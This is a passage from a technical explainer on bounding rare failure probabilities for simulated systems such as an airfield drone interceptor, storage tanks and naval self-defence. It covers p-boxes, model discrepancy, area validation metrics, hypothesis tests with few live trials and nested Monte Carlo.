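The whole gap comes from the middle interval, so a meter that showed whether glare was above or below 60 would remove the gap. Greater precision below 30 would not change it.

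A Dempster–Shafer structure converts directly into a p-box. Putting each interval's probability at its left end gives the upper curve, and putting it at the right end gives the lower curve. The calculation for distribution-free boxes uses the same logic as belief and plausibility, because each random draw produces a block of conditions that may lie inside the failure region, outside it or across its edge.

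### Intervals with grades

An expert may know more about a parameter than its interval. For example, the expert may judge a mean strength of 50 entirely plausible and values near 45 or 55 barely plausible. Fuzzy probabilities represent these judgments by giving each parameter value a membership level between 0 and 1. The values at or above a given level form an interval, which narrows as the level rises. Analysts compute failure bounds for a series of levels and obtain a nested set of ranges.

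Li and colleagues give each of their four parameters a triangular grade that peaks at the central value and falls to zero at the ends of the interval. At level 1, each parameter is fixed at its central value, and the failure probability is 2.67 in 1,000. Near level 0, the range is almost the same as for the parametric box. At level 0.5, every interval is half as wide, and the formula gives bounds of 0.47 and 10.2 in 1,000. Halving the uncertainty in each parameter reduces the ratio between the bounds from 590 to about 22, so collecting data would be worthwhile.

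They describe two other patterns. If the upper bound barely changes from level to level, an owner who cares only about the upper bound has little reason to pay for more data. If neither bound changes much, the physics may interact with the parameters in a complicated way, or the analysts may have left out a source of uncertainty.

The main weakness is how the grades are chosen. Engineers often use triangles because they are simple, but a different shape would assign different ranges to the same levels. It seems safest to use the nested ranges as a sensitivity test, without treating a level as the probability that a range is correct. The test also varies all the parameters together, so it does not show which of them to measure.

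### Bounds from averages alone

Optimal uncertainty quantification bounds the failure probability without using curves. Analysts list what they know about each input, such as its range, mean or variance, and then search every distribution consistent with that list for the lowest and highest failure probability. These bounds are the tightest possible given that information. For constraints of this kind, the extremes occur in distributions concentrated on a few points, so analysts can search only those instead of the infinitely many that fit the list.

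In a simple version of the strength-and-load example with precise inputs, the margin has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 10.8. If engineers know only these two numbers, the failure probability can be anywhere from 0 to 11.4%. In the worst case, the margin is exactly 0 with a probability of 11.4% and about 33.9 otherwise. No real structure behaves like that, but it is consistent with the two numbers. Assuming a normal distribution reduces the upper bound to 0.267%, a factor of more than 40, so most of the apparent safety comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

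In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, Jin and Sun (2025) show how quickly extra information narrows the bounds. In their largest example, a steel ball hits a magnesium plate, and the plate fails if its back bulges by 0.93 centimetres or more. Ten properties of the plate and the impact are uncertain by plus or minus 10%. The true distributions, which the bounding calculation did not use directly, give a failure probability of 0.0134.

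| Information about each input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | 0 | 1 |
| Range, mean and variance | 0 | 0.089 |
| Probability of each of eight parts of the range | 0.0003 | 0.0485 |
| Probability, mean and variance within each of the eight parts | 0.0131 | 0.0136 |

The result in the last row is impressive, but it requires about 230 exact numbers for the ten inputs, and anyone who had them would nearly know the distributions. Jin and Sun could supply them because they had chosen the true distributions themselves. They also assumed that the inputs were independent. Their third row relates to the glare meter because, when analysts know only the probability of each part of the range, the optimal bounds equal belief and plausibility.

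A decision rule compares the bounds with a ceiling, the highest acceptable failure probability. A system is certifiably safe if the upper bound is no higher than the ceiling, and certifiably unsafe if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the information is insufficient to classify the system, as with the interceptor whose failure probability is between 0.23 and 1.35 in 1,000.

Rare failures are harder to bound from below. Jin and Sun tested a roof truss with a true failure probability of about 5 in 10 million. Their best upper bound was 8.6 in 100,000, about 170 times too high, and the lower bound never rose above zero. They attribute the excess mainly to using only the range for four of the eight inputs. The upper bound would still be low enough for an owner who accepts a failure probability of up to 1 in 1,000. An owner with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could not tell from the same analysis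 whether the truss met it, although the true probability is about 20 times below that limit.

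## How is the simulator's own error added to the range?

A probability box accounts for uncertainty about a simulator's inputs but does not account for error in the simulator itself. Analysts can add that error in two main ways. They can include an error term in the model and estimate it from live results, or they can measure the gap between simulated and live results and widen the box by that amount. Both methods estimate the size of the error, whereas a hypothesis test only checks whether the live results contradict the simulator.

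### Small errors and rare failures

Suppose again that the interceptor fires at any object with a likeness score of 80 or more, and that the highest score of any harmless object is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. In the simulator the mean is 44.6, so the threshold is 3.54 standard deviations above it and the failure probability is 200 in a million. If real scores average 10 points higher than simulated ones, a bias of one standard deviation, the failure probability is 5,500 in a million. If they average 10 points lower, it is about 3 in a million. If the owner knows only that the bias is at most one standard deviation in either direction, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 2,000 times the lower bound.

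The same bias matters much less when failures are common. If the threshold were only one standard deviation above the mean, the interceptor would fail in 16% of engagements, and the bias would change that to between 2.3% and 50%, a factor of 22. In a normal tail, moving the mean by $b$ standard deviations towards failure multiplies the failure probability by roughly $e^{zb}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations to failure. Small errors in the simulator therefore change the failure rate by a larger factor when the weapon looks safer.

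A bias of only 4.5 points brings the interceptor's failure probability to its ceiling of 1 in 1,000. If the simulated mean is right but the real standard deviation is 11.5, the failure probability is also about 1 in 1,000.

### Learning the error from live results

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, treated the simulator's error as one more unknown. They wrote each live result $z_i$ as a sum of three terms:

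$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta(x_i,\theta)$ is the simulator's output under conditions $x_i$ with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. The middle term, $\delta(x_i)$, is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the simulator that remains even with the best parameter values. For the interceptor, $z_i$ could be the score a gull received in a live trial, and $\eta$ the score the simulator gives the same gull in the same light.

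The analysts start with a prior for $\theta$ and a prior for $\delta$. For the discrepancy, Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that usually favours smooth ones. In its simplest form it is centred on zero, so before any data arrive, the simulator's output is as likely to be too high as too low. The analysts then update both priors with the live results. To predict, they draw many pairs of $\theta$ and $\delta$ from the updated distribution. For each pair, they add $\delta$ to the simulator's output and calculate a failure probability. The result is a distribution over failure probabilities, as in a hierarchical model, but it now includes uncertainty about the simulator's structure.

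### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested this method on a machine that turns effort into work. Their simulator multiplies the effort $x$ by an efficiency $\beta$. The real machine loses a larger share of its work to friction at higher efforts, and delivers $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. The true efficiency is 0.65, which the machine approaches only at very low effort. At an effort of 4, the simulator with the true efficiency gives 2.60, while the machine delivers 2.17.

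*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows that if analysts fit $\beta$ while ignoring the discrepancy, more data can make them more confident in a wrong estimate. With 11 observations at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.023. With 91 observations, it is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which puts the true value 17 standard deviations away.

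Adding a discrepancy term stops this false precision. The range of plausible efficiencies becomes much wider and no longer closes in on the wrong value as data accumulate, but in O'Hagan's results it still misses 0.65. This is because different combinations of efficiency and discrepancy can give the same output. At an effort of 4, an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives 2.17, and so does an efficiency of 0.55 with a discrepancy of −0.03. For any efficiency, some discrepancy curve reproduces the machine perfectly. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, because even unlimited data within the tested range could not determine the efficiency.

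The choice between the combinations therefore depends on the priors. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but friction always makes the discrepancy negative, so the fit compensates by lowering the efficiency. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, compared several assumptions on this machine. The estimates from 31 observations are below, with O'Hagan's fit without a discrepancy included for comparison.

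| Assumption about the discrepancy | Estimated efficiency (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|
| There is none | 0.570 |
| Gaussian process centred on zero | 0.535 |
| It averages zero over the whole tested range | 0.574 |
| It averages zero at efforts up to 1 | 0.629 |
| It starts at zero and becomes more negative | 0.641 |

The plain Gaussian process gives a worse central estimate than using no discrepancy term, but the width of its range better reflects the uncertainty. The models in the last two rows do better because they include real knowledge about friction. Li and Xiong could recover 0.650 by supplying the exact average discrepancy, but calculating that average requires already knowing the efficiency.

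The last row needs conditions on the slope of the discrepancy at particular efforts, and these conditions are not always known. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, a course text for physicists, notes that people often find it hard to make such precise statements and easier to judge where a theory is more or less reliable. The interceptor's testers could probably say that the simulator is better in flat light than in glare, but not by how much.

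### Beyond the tested conditions

The trade-off does little harm to predictions within the range of the data. O'Hagan's predictions for an effort of 1.5 improve as data accumulate, because every plausible combination has to fit the nearby observations. More observations do not help at an effort of 6, because the data end at 4. A Gaussian process returns to its average of zero far from the data, so the prediction there depends on the simulator alone.

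Knowing the true efficiency would not solve this. At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0. The simulator gives 3.4 with the wrong efficiency of 0.57 and 3.9 with the right one, because the wrong value partly compensates for friction. To predict well, analysts also need to know how the discrepancy behaves at efforts they have not tested. That information can only come from a prior.

Extrapolation can fail badly. O'Hagan's other example is an object that warms in a hot medium and then cools with it. Its real temperature peaks at 12.2, about 2.2 units of time after the start. When he fitted a simulator without a discrepancy term to 91 observations from the first unit of time, it predicted a peak of 19.4 with a standard deviation of about 1.6.

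The interceptor's owner could face the same problem. Suppose all the live trials take place at noon in summer, and live scores average 3 points higher than simulated ones. Two explanations would fit these trials. The real camera may be blurrier than its settings in the simulator imply, in which case the gap would also be about 3 points in winter. Or the simulated glare may be too weak, in which case the gap might grow to 9 points under a low winter sun. The first explanation would raise the winter failure probability from the simulated 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and the second would raise it to about 4 in 1,000.

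*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern across the test conditions. This is sensible when there is plenty of data, but O'Hagan notes that even the simple machine needs many observations before its curvature is visible. So if no pattern appears after a few live trials, that is only weak evidence that the simulator is right.

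### Widening the box by an area

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, developed an alternative that can leave the simulator's parameters alone. Analysts run the simulator under the conditions of a set of live trials and draw the cumulative curve $F$ of its outputs. They draw the live results as a second curve, $S_n$, which rises by $1/n$ at each of the $n$ measurements. The area validation metric is the area between the two:

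$$d=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F(y)-S_n(y)\right|dy$$

The area has the same units as the output. If live scores follow the simulated distribution but are 4.5 points higher, the area is 4.5 points with many trials. The analysts then move the left edge of the p-box left by $d$ and the right edge right by $d$. For the interceptor, with otherwise exact inputs, this gives a failure probability between 0.3 and 10 in 10,000.

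With few trials, the metric also includes sampling noise. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, acknowledge that the metric cannot distinguish good agreement with few data from poor agreement with many, but they like that it grows in both cases. Even if the interceptor's simulator were perfect, thirty live trials would produce an average area of about 2.3 points, and the failure bounds would be 0.8 and 4.7 in 10,000, which more trials would narrow.

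A more serious weakness for a weapon is that the metric mostly reflects ordinary engagements. It works well for an error that shifts every engagement, but it can almost entirely miss one that causes rare failures. The friendly quadcopter missing from the simulator's library, for example, raises the real failure probability to about 1.9 in 1,000. The interceptor fires at it one time in three only if the quadcopter scores about 31 points higher than a typical harmless object. But the quadcopter appears in only 1 of 200 engagements, so it adds 31/200, or about 0.15 points, to the area. Even with unlimited live data, widening the box by that much would raise the upper bound only from 2.0 to 2.1 in 10,000.

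To estimate the area under untested conditions, analysts calculate it under several tested conditions, fit a trend and extend it. They add a margin from the trend's prediction interval, which widens with distance from the data. Roy and Balch illustrate this with a rocket nozzle that has to produce 2,600 newtons of thrust with 95% confidence at a pressure of 6 megapascals. Their invented test data cover only 1 to 3 megapascals, where the area ranges from 23.0 to 28.8 newtons. A straight line fitted to their five values reaches about 36 newtons at 6 megapascals, and a 95% prediction interval adds about 10 newtons.

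Considering only uncertain inputs, Roy and Balch find that the nozzle produces at least 2,648 newtons with 95% confidence, so it passes. Subtracting 45 newtons for the simulator's structure leaves 2,602, which is barely enough. Subtracting another 37 for their estimate of numerical error leaves 2,565, so the nozzle fails.

This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues. Roy and Balch say it does not cover physical effects that appear only under the new conditions, and they suggest asking experts about those. They also suggest that calibration may be appropriate for predictions within the tested range, and they use the widened box outside it. This division seems reasonable for the interceptor too, because Kennedy and O'Hagan's method works best between observations.

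### 450 tanks of mystery liquid

Sandia National Laboratories set a public challenge in which a fictional company had to decide whether it could safely keep its 450 pressurised storage tanks in service for a few years while it ordered replacements. One tank had exceeded a safety specification in a routine test, though it had not failed. The company would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 probability that the stress in a tank's wall exceeded the strength of the metal.

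*Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) describes the solution of a team centred on Virginia Tech. The team had measurements from only six tanks. Nobody had measured stress, only how far the walls bulged. The strength measurements came from ten places on a single tank. The simulator modelled the cylindrical part of a tank but not its rounded ends.

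The team judged the data too scarce for much calibration and used them to estimate the simulator's error instead. They first built a p-box for the stress from 50 combinations of the fixed unknowns, with 200 random draws for each. They then converted measured bulges into stresses using a relationship fitted to the simulator's outputs, so the "experimental" stresses were not fully independent of the simulator.

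The tests used lower pressures than the pressure of interest, and different liquid compositions. The team used u-pooling to transfer the results to the conditions of interest. They found the percentile of each test stress in the distribution simulated for that test, then took the stress at the same percentile in the distribution simulated for the conditions of interest. For example, they replaced a stress at the 90th percentile for its test with the 90th percentile of the stresses simulated at the higher pressure. The method assumes that the simulator's error stays at the same percentile when conditions change.

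Two tests gave ten stress values, five from different locations in each test. The area where the test values exceeded the simulated ones was 2,210 pounds per square inch (psi), and the area where they fell below was only 21 psi, so the simulator mostly underestimated stress. Because there were only ten values, the team applied a safety factor of about 2.7 and concluded that the real stress could be between 1,878 psi lower and 4,067 psi higher than the simulated stress. The five values from each test probably share some errors, so even this factor may be too small.

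To save computing time, the team ran these simulations on a medium mesh, which added a numerical error of up to 24.1%, the largest source of uncertainty in the analysis. Finer meshes always gave lower stresses, so the team added this error only to the lower side of the box. This widened the range without changing the upper failure bound.

Choudhary and colleagues reported a failure probability between 0 and 3.4 in 1,000. They judged the tanks unsafe because the upper bound exceeded the company's limit, though they accepted that the tanks might be safe. Under the decision rule that calls a system unsafe only if the lower bound exceeds the limit, the same range would have been inconclusive.

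The upper bound is doubtful. The team took it from the point where the highest stress curve crosses the lowest strength curve, at about 39,500 psi. Stress has a 0.34% chance of being above that value, and strength has a 0.34% chance of being below it. Neither figure is the chance that stress exceeds strength in the same tank, which depends on how the two vary together. If they are independent, the team's fitted curves give an upper bound of about 1.8 in 10,000, well within the limit. If nothing is known about how they vary together, the upper bound is about 6 in 1,000. Whether the tanks passed therefore depended on an assumption that was not explicit in the reported range.

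The tanks also show how strongly an error in the simulator affects the tail. The 4,067 psi the team added for error in the simulator's structure raised the middle of the highest stress curve by about 15%. Under the assumption of independence, it raised the upper failure bound about fortyfold, from roughly 4 in a million to 180 in a million.

### Cameras, motion and behaviour

An interceptor's simulator has to reproduce the aircraft's motion, the images from its camera and the behaviour of everything around it. Motion is the easiest to check. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019) defines the discrepancy of a moving system as the observed value minus the modelled one at each moment. Testers can feed the commands from a flight log into the simulator and compare the simulated path with the recorded one. One flight gives thousands of comparisons, but all of them come from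 the same aircraft in the same day's wind.

Rendered camera images are harder to check, because a difference that no person would notice may change what the recognition software detects. Comparing likeness scores is therefore more useful than comparing pixels. Testers can rebuild a recorded encounter in the simulator, with the same bird, distance and sun, and subtract the simulated score from the live one. Repeating this at different distances and levels of glare gives them the data for a discrepancy term that depends on both. The term describes the images and the software together, so a software update can make it out of date.

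Testers can rarely get such pairs for behaviour, because a gull, for example, will not repeat the same flight. They can still compare distributions, such as how close birds come to the interceptor, and the area metric suits this. The metric would again give little weight to rare behaviour, even though that behaviour may cause the failures.

Errors in these parts can also add up. Suppose the camera model could make simulated scores up to 4 points too low, and the behaviour model up to 3 points. With either error alone, the interceptor's failure probability would be at most 8 in 10,000, which is below its ceiling. Both together could make the scores 7 points too low, which gives a failure probability of 23 in 10,000.

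## What can a handful of live trials show about a simulator?

Measuring a simulator's error takes a lot of live data. With only a few trials, testers more often use a hypothesis test. They start by assuming that the simulator matches reality, then calculate how likely live results at least as unusual as theirs would be under that assumption. If this probability, called the p-value, is below 0.05, they usually conclude that the simulator is wrong.

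When failures are rare, a few live trials can miss even a large error in the simulator. Testers learn more if they measure how close each trial came to failure, and if they hold trials in the conditions where they trust the simulator least.

### Counting failures

Testers can use Fisher's exact test for pass-or-fail results. In an example from the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), a simulated system succeeds in 8 of 22 runs and the real one in 1 of 4 trials. The test holds the total fixed at nine successes in 26 attempts and calculates how likely each split of those successes between simulator and reality would be if both had the same success rate. The split in the example is the most likely one, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible.

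But four live trials could hardly have led to another conclusion. With 8 successes in 22 simulated runs, only four successes in four live trials would have given a p-value below 0.05. The Department of Defense warns that passing such a test cannot prove that the simulator agrees with live trials, because the test starts by assuming that it does.

The airfield interceptor failed in 20 of 100,000 simulated runs and in none of its 30 live trials, so the simulator passes the test here too. If the simulated rate were right, the chance of any failure in 30 trials would be only 0.6%, so a single failure would have been enough to reject the simulator.

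| Real failure probability | Chance of no failure in 30 trials | Chance that the test exposes the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the ceiling) | 97% | 3% |
| 1.9 in 1,000 (with the missing quadcopter) | 95% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 26% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 79% |

An interceptor that fails once in 100 engagements has a failure rate ten times the ceiling and fifty times what its simulator predicted, yet it would complete 30 trials without a failure 74% of the time. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 3/30, or 1 in 10.

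The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real error, and testers can calculate it before running any trials. If the real failure rate were 1 in 100, they would need 161 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the simulator's error. If it were 1 in 1,000, they would need about 5,500. The number rises so steeply because even a correct simulator would predict an occasional failure in thousands of trials, so testers would need to see four failures before they could conclude that the simulator was wrong.

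### Measuring near misses

A trial without a failure still produces measurements. The interceptor's testers, for example, can record the highest likeness score of any harmless object in each trial. Suppose these scores average 4.5 points higher in reality than in the simulator, which is enough to raise the failure probability to the ceiling. With 30 live trials, comparing the average live and simulated scores would detect this bias 69% of the time, while counting failures would detect it 3% of the time. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 10, but the average of 30 has a standard error of only 1.8, so a bias of 4.5 points is usually detectable. Miss distance and tracking error offer the same advantage for other weapons.

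Averages may not reveal other errors. For example, a real standard deviation of 11.5 instead of 10 would also bring the failure probability to about the ceiling, but a standard test of the spread would detect the difference in fewer than a third of 30-trial programmes.

Goodness-of-fit tests compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the live and simulated results. The area metric instead adds up the gap over all values. With 30 live trials and many simulated runs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the simulator only if the largest gap exceeds about 25 percentage points. A bias of 4.5 points produces a gap of about 18 percentage points, so the test would often miss it. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, the test provides almost no information about rare failures.

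An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the simulator is wrong by more than some tolerance unless the live results show otherwise. If the tolerance is 4.5 points and the testers allow a 5% risk of accepting a simulator with a larger bias, the average live score from 30 trials has to fall within about 1.5 points of the simulated one. A perfect simulator would pass only 59% of the time. With ten trials, no result could pass. Equivalence tests suit a safety decision better because running fewer trials makes a simulator harder to approve, whereas under the usual test it makes approval easier.

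None of this works for an object that never appears in the trials, and 30 ordinary trials would probably not include the friendly quadcopter that the simulator lacks. If it did appear, it would typically score about 76. The interceptor would probably hold its fire, so the trial would not count as a failure. But in the simulator a harmless object scores that high only about once in 1,000 engagements, so anyone who looked at the scores would have good reason to investigate.

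### One shot per condition

Live shots are expensive, so testers often spread them out and fire one at each combination of range, altitude and target. They then have no live distribution to compare with the simulated one. McGinnity (2016), in *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, recommends Fisher's combined probability test for this situation. The testers run the simulator many times under each condition and find what share of the simulated shots were at least as extreme as the live one. They then combine these shares, $p_1$ to $p_N$, into one number:

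$$X=-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

If the simulator is right, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2N$ degrees of freedom, and a large value counts against the simulator.

For example, suppose a missile is fired once in each of five conditions, and each time it misses by more than 85% of its simulated shots did. Every $p_i$ is 0.15, which is unremarkable alone. Together they give $X = 19.0$ and a combined p-value of 0.04, so the testers would reject the simulator. Several weak discrepancies can thus add up to a rejection. The test is also sensitive to a single bad condition, as McGinnity notes. Four shots at the median of the simulated results and a fifth with a $p_i$ of 0.0005 give a combined p-value of 0.02. The testers then have to look at the individual shots to find where the simulator went wrong.

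The test needs measurements. If testers record only that the interceptor did not fail, every $p_i$ is 1 and adds nothing to $X$, while each extra trial raises the value $X$ has to reach.

Combining results can also hide errors. In one of McGinnity's examples, four live results are 15, 12, 6 and 9, and the simulated results for the same conditions are 9, 15, 12 and 6. The simulator is wrong in every condition, by as much as a factor of two. Yet the average difference is zero, and a goodness-of-fit test on the pooled results would show a perfect match, because both lists contain the same four numbers.

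McGinnity therefore prefers statistical models that show how the simulator's error changes with conditions. One method is to fit a single regression to the live and simulated results. It includes a term for whether each result is live, and further terms that let the difference between live and simulated results vary with conditions such as range. Another method is to fit a fast approximation to the simulator's outputs and use it to predict an interval for each new live shot. If most of the shots that fall outside their intervals took place at low altitude, the testers know to fix how the simulator handles low altitude. Both methods need more data than a single overall test. With too few live shots, the regression has low power and will tend to show no difference even where one exists.

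### Checking predicted probabilities

Some simulators predict a probability for each trial, such as a 60% chance that a radar detects a target. Testers can compare these predictions with what happened. The Department of Defense distinguishes calibration, meaning that events predicted at 60% happen about 60% of the time, from discrimination, meaning that successes tend to occur in trials with a higher predicted probability of success.

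Its worked example has 23 trials:

| Predicted chance of success | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 |
| 60% | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 |

The simulator predicted 14.7 successes and there were 14, so overall calibration looks good. To measure discrimination, the testers pair every success with every failure, which makes 126 pairs. The success had the higher predicted probability in 56 pairs and the lower one in 15, and the rest were ties. Dividing the difference of 41 by 126 gives an index of 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The simulator is therefore only moderately good at separating easy trials from hard ones.

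Neither check works well when failures are rare. The interceptor's live trials contain no failures, so there are no pairs to compare. Overall accuracy looks very high, but that is little evidence that the simulator's failure probabilities are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. A simulator that gave a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 for each of the 30 trials would score 0.00000004, but one that gave 1 in 100 would score 0.0001, which also looks almost perfect. The checks are more useful for intermediate events whose outcomes vary more, such as whether the camera detects a drone at two kilometres.

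### A score from 0 to 9

The Department of Defense also recommends summarising the evidence as a Model Validation Level, a score from 0 to 9. The score depends on how closely the simulator matches the comparison data, how authoritative those data are, and how much of the intended range of conditions they cover. Authority is rated from 1 for expert judgement to 8 for live tests of the system and 9 for real operations. A simulator cannot score higher than its best data, so one that matches laboratory tests perfectly gets no credit for matching the field.

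The closeness of the match, or fidelity, is a number between 0 and 1:

$$f=\exp\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{\bar x_m-\bar x_r}{s_r}\right)^2\right]\exp\left[-\frac{(s_m-s_r)^2}{s_m s_r}\right]$$

Here $\bar x_m$ and $\bar x_r$ are the average simulated and real results, and $s_m$ and $s_r$ are their standard deviations, adjusted slightly for the precision of the measurements. With a bias of 4.5 points, the interceptor's simulator has a fidelity of 0.90. If the real standard deviation is 11.5 instead of 10, its fidelity is 0.98. Either error makes the real failure probability about five times the simulated one. The score may be useful for tracking a simulator as it develops, but a high score is not evidence that the simulator predicts rare failures accurately.

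### Choosing where to test

Testers can do much better if they choose their trials to expose errors. Suppose they suspect that the interceptor mishandles friendly quadcopters, and they fly one past it ten times. The interceptor fires at this type one time in three, so it has a 98% chance of firing at least once, whereas 30 ordinary trials have only a 5% chance of including any failure. The results then need to be weighted by how often the situation occurs in real engagements. If the interceptor fired three times in ten, and this quadcopter appears in 1 of 200 real engagements, these errors would add about 1.5 in 1,000 to the failure probability, which alone exceeds the ceiling.

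Testers can use the simulator to help choose the trials even if its predictions are poor. McGinnity describes the Weapons Analysis Facility, which connects a real torpedo's guidance section to a simulated ocean. The facility's accuracy is limited because it cannot fully reproduce ocean conditions, but analysts can vary dozens of factors, find those that matter most, and plan the costly shots at sea around them. This approach cannot reveal a factor missing from the simulator. The interceptor's testers would have to hear about the quadcopter from someone at the airfield, or keep some trials in ordinary, unscripted conditions and hope to encounter it.

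Testing components separately provides many more comparisons for the same money. For example, testers could play 10,000 recordings of real gulls through the interceptor's recognition software without flying anything. They would learn a lot about recognition, but nothing about how the interceptor's movement changes what the camera sees. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, therefore treats validating the whole system as more important than validating every part in its guidance. Once developers have used a trial to correct the simulator, that trial is no longer independent evidence that the simulator is right.

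### Missiles fired at an empty ship

The US Navy needs to know the probability that a ship will defeat a raid of anti-ship cruise missiles, which it calls the probability of raid annihilation. A ship's combat system is highly automated but serves a human crew. It combines data from several radars, tracks the incoming missiles and calculates ways to engage them. The Navy can't safely fire missiles straight at a crewed ship, so it fires them at a remotely controlled old destroyer fitted with the combat system. It also holds a few firings against a real ship of the class being tested, and relies on simulation for the rest. DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* says that the live firings demonstrate a limited capability and supply data to validate the simulation.

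The amphibious ship LPD 17 was the first to use this approach. *A Case Study of T&E Data Supporting A Simulation* (Ortiz, 2006) describes a plan for 1,600 simulated runs. The plan combined five kinds of missile, two locations and two levels of radar visibility into 20 cases, and ran each case once for every combination of five times of day, eight directions of attack and two seasons. The share of successes among a case's 80 runs was its probability of raid annihilation. At two hours a run, the programme would take 40 weeks. If 76 of a case's 80 runs succeeded, the 95% interval would still be about 88% to 99%, before any allowance for error in the simulator. Because each combination ran only once, nobody could tell whether a failure at sunset was due to the light or to chance.

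To validate the testbed, the team planned to recreate each live event in it and compare the results. But DOT&E (2015) reported that simulations, though useful, had been unable to reproduce the results of many tests on the remotely controlled ship. DOT&E's *Ship Self Defense for DDG 1000* reports that the Navy found severe problems when it tested the destroyer's combat system on that ship, while the corresponding simulation was still unfinished. Live firings thus helped find faults in both the weapon and the simulator.

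The Navy has struggled to keep up even this small number of trials. By 2020 it had carried out one of the last three tests planned for the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford on the remotely controlled ship. In early 2025, maintenance problems prevented a series of live firings aboard the carrier itself, which had already deployed in 2023. DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* describes these firings as necessary to validate the simulation, and the Navy had not rescheduled them. The Navy expects to retire the remotely controlled ship in fiscal year 2029, and *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no clear plan to replace it.

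### Missile defence and the F-35

There is even less live data for checking simulations of ballistic missile defence. The US system links radars, command centres and interceptors developed by separate programmes. Software tracks the incoming missiles, separates warheads from other objects and plans the engagements. Human crews operate the system, and each interceptor steers itself after launch. Dent and Parsons write in *System-Level Accreditation Challenges for the Ballistic Missile Defense System* that only flight tests use the real equipment throughout, and that cost, scheduling, the environment and the size of test ranges limit these tests. Many scenarios have no real event to compare with a simulation. Dent and Parsons also warn that a small error in one element can grow as an engagement proceeds, so checking each radar and interceptor separately cannot validate the whole system.

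When live trials are few, testers can narrow the claim they make for a simulation. They might approve it for assessing the defence of the United States against strategic missiles from one country, rather than missile defence in general. If the evidence doesn't support even that, they narrow the purpose further or leave it to a future test. This keeps them from treating a few flight tests as evidence about every possible attack. But a narrower approval adds no evidence about the scenarios it excludes, which a commander may still have to face.

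The F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment is the least automated of these examples, because human pilots fly simulated aircraft that run the F-35's own software. It can simulate threats that test ranges can't provide. Testers validated it by comparing its components and the whole simulation with flight-test data. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that officials approved it "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and that 65 deficiencies affecting its models of the F-35, the battlespace and other forces remained when testing began. DOT&E reviewed the measures taken to compensate for these deficiencies and judged that the tests would be adequate.

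Pilots completed 64 trials that month: 11 defending against aircraft, 22 defending against cruise missiles and 31 attacking. These were the final 42% of the mission trials required for the F-35's initial operational testing, according to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*. The simulation therefore supplied a large part of the evidence, but from a small sample. Even 64 trials without a failure would show only that the probability of failure in the simulation was below about 5%. The simulation also needs new approval as the aircraft changes. The version for the next software release still needed validation in 2025, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gives fiscal year 2027 as the planned date for approval.

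### An aircraft flown by learned software

In 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Developers had trained the agents in simulation and revised the software during the flight programme. Such revisions make live evidence harder to accumulate. If testers make 30 flights but change the software after every tenth, they have ten trials of each version. They can combine all 30 only if they can argue that the changes did not affect the behaviour under test. This is difficult for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one manoeuvre may alter others.

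## How are the bounds computed when failures are rare?

To find the bounds, analysts have to estimate the failure probability separately for each set of values that the unknown parameters might have. When failures are rare, even one estimate can take hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. Several methods need far fewer runs, but careless use of them can make the range between the bounds too narrow without any sign of the error.

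### Two loops

The simplest method, nested Monte Carlo, uses two loops, which match the two layers of a hierarchical model. In each round of the outer loop, analysts choose values for the fixed unknowns, such as the sensor's noise. In the inner loop, they simulate many engagements with those values and record the share that end in failure. After perhaps 1,000 outer rounds, they report the lowest and highest shares as the bounds on the failure rate.

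If the failure probability is $p$, an inner loop of $N$ runs has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. When 2 runs in 10,000 fail, getting 100 failures takes about 500,000 runs, and repeating this for 1,000 outer values takes 500 million. On 1,000 processors, the calculation takes about six days if each run lasts one second, and over nine years if each lasts ten minutes. The lower bound is even harder to compute if some outer values reduce the failure probability to 3 in a million, because 500,000 runs will then produce an average of 1.5 failures, and about one time in five they will produce none.

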